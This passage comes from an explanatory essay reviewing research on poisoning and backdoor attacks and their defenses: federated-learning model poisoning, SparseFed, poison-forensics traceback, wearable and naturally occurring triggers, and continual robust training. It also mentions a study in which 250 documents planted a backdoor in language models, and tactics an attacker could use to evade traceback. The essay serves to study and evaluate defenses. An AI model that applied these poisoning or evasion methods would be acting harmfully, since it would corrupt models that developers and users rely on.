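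This is a strong objection to treating Bhagoji's results as a forecast for phone keyboards, because his smallest share of attackers, one participant in 100, is a hundred times the proposed ceiling. It is a weaker objection to the threat itself, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy. A model that mislabels one sandal would pass their test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 8 of 80,000 participants, exactly 0.01%, to make a word-prediction model give the attacker's chosen word half the time, though that system had no defense.

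Shejwalkar and colleagues also seem too generous when they call undefended systems "highly robust". They say in the same paper that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a company, and their own undefended system lost ten points. Their upper limits come from surveys and conversations with experts, not from a count of compromised devices.

Bhagoji's ten participants look more like a group of banks or hospitals training a model together, where one dishonest or hacked member makes up 10% of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely too, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Those safeguards lower the risk, but many professionally maintained systems get hacked.

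Researchers still disagree about which attacks are realistic. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) cites both a paper titled *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and another whose title includes "Yes, You Really Can". *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. It considers backdoored updates sent over many rounds the more realistic threat because they require no privileged access. This threat is closer to Bhagoji's attack than to Bagdasaryan's, but it favors an attacker who controls several participants.

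### SparseFed and the conditions for adopting a defense

Bhagoji thinks companies will probably adopt defenses only if they "provide guarantees and do not impact performance significantly". He says his group's defense against model poisoning, SparseFed, meets both conditions.

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), co-authored by Bhagoji, combines clipping with a limit on how much of the model can change at once. The server clips each update, averages them, and applies only the $k$ largest entries of the result, saving the rest for later rounds. Attackers need large entries for the parameters they want to change, but clipping keeps their entries small.

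The guarantee limits how far an attacker can push the model from where honest training would have taken it. If $D_t$ is that distance after round $t$, the proof rests on

$$D_t\le(1+\lambda wc)\,D_{t-1}+\lambda(\rho+2\gamma)$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ is the most the attacker can add to the average update, $\gamma$ limits how much of the update the server leaves out, and $c$ measures how strongly a change in the model alters the next update. The first term matters most, because it makes early damage compound. Without SparseFed, $w$ is the total number of parameters, 7 million for one of the networks tested. With SparseFed it is at most $2k$, or 2,000 when $k$ is 1,000.

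That is a big improvement, but the bound is still large. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $c=1/4$, the value the paper derives for a single-layer network, the bound on earlier damage grows 51-fold every round, or more than 130,000-fold after three rounds. Panda and colleagues concede that their bound may be loose. It also applies to the distance between two models, not to their answers, so it doesn't guarantee that a given sandal will keep its label. The theorem doesn't cover detection, although Bhagoji's research statement describes the result as a "provable trade-off" between detectability and effectiveness.

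The experimental results are better evidence. Panda and colleagues simulated 100,000 devices. Attackers working together controlled 2% of them and tried to change the labels of 500 chosen images. The table gives the attackers' success rate on those images.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% |
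| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% |

Trimmed mean drops extreme values and Bulyan drops updates that lie far from the rest. Bulyan failed because the attackers all sent the same update, so their updates didn't look like outliers. The attackers who defeated clipping were targeting particular images and controlled 2% of devices, 200 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, which may explain why Shejwalkar's team found clipping sufficient. At 0.01%, a server choosing 100 devices per round would pick an attacker about once in 100 rounds, instead of two in every round.

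SparseFed also lowers accuracy by more than the 1% maximum stated in its paper. In the paper's own test without attackers, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.0% with $k$ at 50,000, and to 79.8% with $k$ at 1,000, the setting the paper reports for the networks in the table above. The 1% figure fits only a comparison between SparseFed with $k$ at 50,000 and clipping alone, which reached 88.0%.

SparseFed only partly meets Bhagoji's two conditions, and other defenses have also fallen short. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging and clipping both reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but clipping had no established guarantee. Two defenses with certified guarantees reached 74.2% and 64.1%. The researchers also reported that, as of 2021, all federated learning applications in use relied on plain averaging.

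## Tracing poisoned data, finding risks in datasets and adapting to new attacks

SparseFed tries to stop a poisoning attack before it succeeds, but Bhagoji thinks developers should also prepare for the attacks that get through. He writes in his research statement that attacks on training are harder to protect against because the amount of data an attacker has to corrupt "is often small". A defense can also run too early. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a server after the developer has checked the training data but before training starts.

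They built a system that traces one observed failure back to the training data that caused it. Once a company has identified that data, it can drop the supplier or secure the server.

### From one failure back to the poisoned data

Suppose the face-recognition lock on an office door opens for a stranger in sunglasses. The company gives the traceback system the stranger's photograph, the name the lock wrongly gave the stranger, the model and all the training data. The system then takes four steps.

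1. For every training photograph, it computes how the network's last layer would have to change for the model to give every name the same probability, as if it had learned nothing from that photograph. Photographs that call for similar changes influenced the model in similar ways.
2. It uses these results to sort the photographs into two clusters.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one cluster. To do this, it fine-tunes the copy to give equal probabilities on those photographs while still naming the others correctly.
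4. It shows the copy the stranger's photograph. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong name as before, the forgotten cluster wasn't responsible, and the system sets it aside.

The system then splits the remaining photographs again, and stops when it can't split them or clear any more of them. In symbols, it clears a cluster when

$$\ell(F(x_a),y_a)\ge\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)$$

where $x_a$ is the stranger's photograph, $y_a$ is the wrong name, $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the copy that has forgotten the cluster, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss.

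This test works because removing clean data makes the poisoned data a larger share of what remains, which strengthens the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09, equivalent to a probability of about 91%. Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and forgetting a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

Working with clusters also avoids a problem with older methods, which estimate the effect of each training example separately. One poisoned example usually does very little, because the attack depends on many together. When Shan and colleagues tried one of these older methods, its precision and recall on CIFAR-10 were below 69%, and on the much larger ImageNet it hadn't finished after 15 days.

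Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the system flags. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was between 98.4% and 99.8% and recall between 96.8% and 99.9%. If 5,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, for example, the system flags about 4,970 images, about 25 of them clean. The poisoned examples it misses seem to contribute little to the attack. In a test on faces, relaunching the attack without the missed photographs lowered its success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when the same number of poisoned photographs were left out at random.

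### Attackers who know about the traceback

Shan and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew how the system worked and could read all the training data. The table shows three tactics against a face-recognition model, each at the setting that weakened the traceback most while the attack still worked at least sometimes.

| Attacker's tactic | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
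| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Make the poison resemble innocent data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 10,000 decoys between poison and innocent data | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Split the poison into two groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

The paper states that the most effective tactic reduced the traceback's precision and recall by less than 4%, but the decoys lowered precision by 5.7 points. With decoys, about 6 of every 100 flagged examples are innocent, which matters if the company is going to accuse someone. However, the decoys also removed most of the attack's effect. A later paper, *UTrace* (2024), reports attacks that evade traceback based on approximate forgetting, which step 3 uses.

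The system also depends on demanding assumptions. Somebody must notice the failure and save the exact input, the company must have kept all its training data, and the attacker must have poisoned no more than half of it. Not every failure comes from poisoning, and the system correctly ruled out poisoning in all of about 2,500 tests with evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes.

Finding the poisoned data doesn't identify the culprit, which is a harder problem. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a failure that the system would trace to an innocent supplier, and they leave the study of that attack to future work. They want reliable records of where data came from and a person to confirm any accusation. They also hope forensics will deter attackers, who would need to evade it every time. Deterrence is plausible for a supplier with a contract, but much less so for an anonymous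 person whose web pages a developer has scraped.

In federated learning, the server never receives the participants' data, so the traceback system can't investigate the model poisoning attack that Bhagoji studied in 2018. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first forensic method for this setting in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The method looks for the dishonest participants instead of the poisoned examples.

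### Everyday objects as triggers

Most research on backdoors uses digital triggers, such as a small square of pixels, which the attacker has to add to the picture between the camera and the model. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) tested triggers that a person can wear. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings, taking 3,205 pictures in total.

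On one common network, six of the seven objects made the model give the attacker's chosen name at least 98% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 98% or more. Earrings worked only 69% of the time and cut ordinary accuracy to 92%. They did worse because they sit away from the middle of the face, which the network mostly relies on. When the researchers edited the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the rate fell to 81%.

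Four existing defenses failed against these triggers. Some rely on poisoned images activating different parts of the network from clean ones, but sunglasses are real objects that resemble things the network has already learned to recognize. One defense found about 40% of the poisoned photographs, but retraining without them lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Traceback, tested later on photographs from the same collection, reached 99.5% precision and 97.1% recall. It had the advantage of starting from an attack that had already happened, whereas a preventive defense has to find a backdoor before anyone uses it.

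The attacks needed roughly 75 to 145 poisoned photographs alongside about 430 ordinary ones. That is few images, but it is 15% to 25% of the training data, which hardly sounds like the "small" amount in Bhagoji's argument. Research on large language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show how much poisoned data a more harmful behavior would need.

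This supports Bhagoji's view that prevention will sometimes fail, but it also makes traceback harder. Shan and colleagues tested only classifiers and poisoned 10% of the data in their main backdoor tests on images. Finding 250 documents among many millions would be a very different task, and running step 1 on every document would take a lot of computation.

### Triggers already present in image collections

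Because photographing volunteers is slow, *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) looks for physical triggers in existing photographs. Many photographs show two objects together. If a collection has enough pictures of people in jeans with guitars, motorcycles or umbrellas, someone can relabel those pictures to make jeans a trigger.

The researchers turned each collection into a graph, with a point for every kind of object and a line between any two that appear in the same picture. The line is heavier when the two objects share more pictures. A well-connected object makes a good trigger because it appears often and with many other objects. From its neighbors, the method picks a set of objects that rarely appear with one another, since overlaps among them would confuse the model during training.

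This produced many candidates in both ImageNet and Open Images, including jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. With 20% of the training data poisoned, models trained on the best Open Images candidates gave the attacker's chosen label for 68% of pictures containing the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Skipping the step that removes overlapping objects lowered the attack's success rate to 63% and accuracy on ordinary pictures to 58%. The same four defenses failed again.

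The paper describes these models as "behaviorally equivalent" to ones trained on specially made photographs, which overstates the similarity. The face backdoors worked almost every time and left accuracy nearly unchanged, while these work about two-thirds of the time and lower accuracy by seven points, which a developer might notice. The method is still useful for testing defenses, which was its main purpose.

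It doesn't show that ImageNet is already poisoned, because the backdoor appears only after someone changes the labels. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues give more direct evidence that a model can be at risk without any poisoning. In 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, they found 315 weaknesses that an attacker could use like backdoors. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. A traceback system may have no poisoned data to find when a model has such a weakness.

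### Updating a defended model

Evasion attacks also change after a company deploys its model. Suppose the company trained its model to resist small $\ell_2$ changes to an image, and researchers then publish an attack that slightly warps the image instead. Training a new model against both attacks is slow. The company could instead fine-tune the existing model on the new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, including Bhagoji, call this approach continual robust training in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025).

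Fine-tuning a model on a new attack weakens its resistance to earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks classified 69.7% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 45.5% after fine-tuning on warped images alone. Fine-tuning next on $\ell_\infty$ attacks cut its accuracy on warped images from 54.5% to 11.2%. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that provided the old resistance, and the new training examples don't penalize the model for losing it. Models trained on old and new attacks together kept much more of their resistance to both, so the attacks aren't simply incompatible.

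Dai and colleagues add a penalty, or regularizer, to the training loss. Before a classifier gives an answer, it computes a score for each class. The farthest that an attack can move the scores of an image $x$ is

$$s(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in N(x)}\|h(\tilde{x})-h(x)\|_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of scores for $x$ and $N(x)$ is the set of images the attacker can make from it. The penalty is the average of $s(x)$ over the training images. A model whose scores barely move under attack will seldom change its answer.

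The justification is a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks, $L_1$ and $L_2$, with $L_1$ the larger. With high probability,

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,(\bar{s}_1+\bar{s}_2)+D$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ are the averages of $s(x)$ under the two attacks over a sample of images, $M$ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, and $D$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. The proof starts with one image and its two attacked versions. Their losses differ by at most $M$ times the distance between their scores. That distance is no more than the distance from the first version back to the original plus the distance from the original to the second. Averaging over the images gives the bound.

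The bound limits only the gap between the two losses, and a useless model that gives every image the same scores has no gap. The bound also compares two attacks on one model, so it can't guarantee that a model will keep its old resistance after fine-tuning, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The case for the regularizer therefore depends on the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, the regularizer reduced the forgetting. After fine-tuning on warped images alone, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell to 62.2% with the regularizer and 45.5% without it. The regularizer also helped against attacks that were not used in training. A model trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks classified 48.2% of warped images correctly with it, up from 2.1% without it.

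The next table gives CIFAR-10 results after the defender has learned of four attacks in turn: $\ell_2$, warping, $\ell_\infty$ and color changes. "Worst attack" counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The hours include initial training and every update.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Average over attacks | Worst attack | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
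| Fine-tune on the newest attack | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Fine-tune on a mix of known attacks | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same mix, with the regularizer | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Fine-tune on the worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Train from scratch on the worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

The regularizer adds 5.5 points to the mixed method's worst-attack accuracy. But fine-tuning on the worst known attack, without a regularizer, scores slightly higher in the same total time. The regularized method, however, does more of the work before deployment. Its last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, so a company could defend against a newly discovered attack sooner. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks still defeats the regularized method on about two-thirds of images.

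The gains were generally much smaller on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where training from scratch did better than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularizer generally didn't help. Dai and colleagues suggest that resisting several attacks at once is too hard on that dataset, where even accuracy on unaltered images was only 60% to 70%. The abstract mentions all three datasets when it reports better robustness, which makes the results look better than they were.

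Continual training also requires the defender to know about the new attack and be able to reproduce it. That is easy when researchers publish the attack, but an attacker who finds it first has no reason to share it.

The idea that some attacks will get through now has wide support. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that developers are distributing models with advanced biological and chemical capabilities behind "safeguards that can be consistently circumvented". This judgment doesn't measure how often people get past the safeguards. In response, they made society's ability to withstand failures and misuse one of their four main research areas, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after deployment.

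Their remedies go well beyond Bhagoji's and include screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching critical software faster, which would limit the harm even if nobody repaired the model. They also emphasize models that anyone can download. A developer can fine-tune its own copy against a new attack, but can't force everyone else to install the update. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so the problem in those cases was that developers hadn't adopted them.

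### Whether Bhagoji's interests shifted

Bhagoji's earliest known talk, in 2016, was about a defense, so his research did not simply move from attacks to forensics and datasets. In 2018 he published a defense that makes a model rely on the directions in which its data vary most, along with his query attacks and his first theoretical work on learning under attack. His work on the limits of robustness continued through 2023, alongside the papers on backdoors and traceback.

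Bhagoji's curriculum vitae lists only one paper on tracing poisoned data, so forensics was a single project rather than a new direction. The study of triggers in image collections is closer to his research on attacks than to a separate interest in datasets. His two grants that run until 2031 also continue older lines of work. One is for continual robustness, on which he gave a talk in December 2025. It is worth 5 million rupees, twice as much as the other, which is for limits.

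His interests have widened more than they have shifted. New attacks take up less of his published work than they did between 2018 and 2022, but he hasn't abandoned them. Another grant, for 2025 to 2026, funds adversarial testing of language models on Indian banking data.

His Spring 2026 course covers a wider range of topics. After the classes on attacks and jailbreaking, Bhagoji taught classes on the leakage of private training data and watermarking, and two on unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen data. Some of these topics match his stated plans to find weaknesses in generative models and give users more control, though a syllabus isn't a research plan.

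The last class covered Fawkes and Glaze, tools that let people subtly alter their own photographs or artwork so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. People who use these tools are corrupting data to protect themselves from the company that collects it. A traceback system could, in principle, help that company find and discard the altered pictures.
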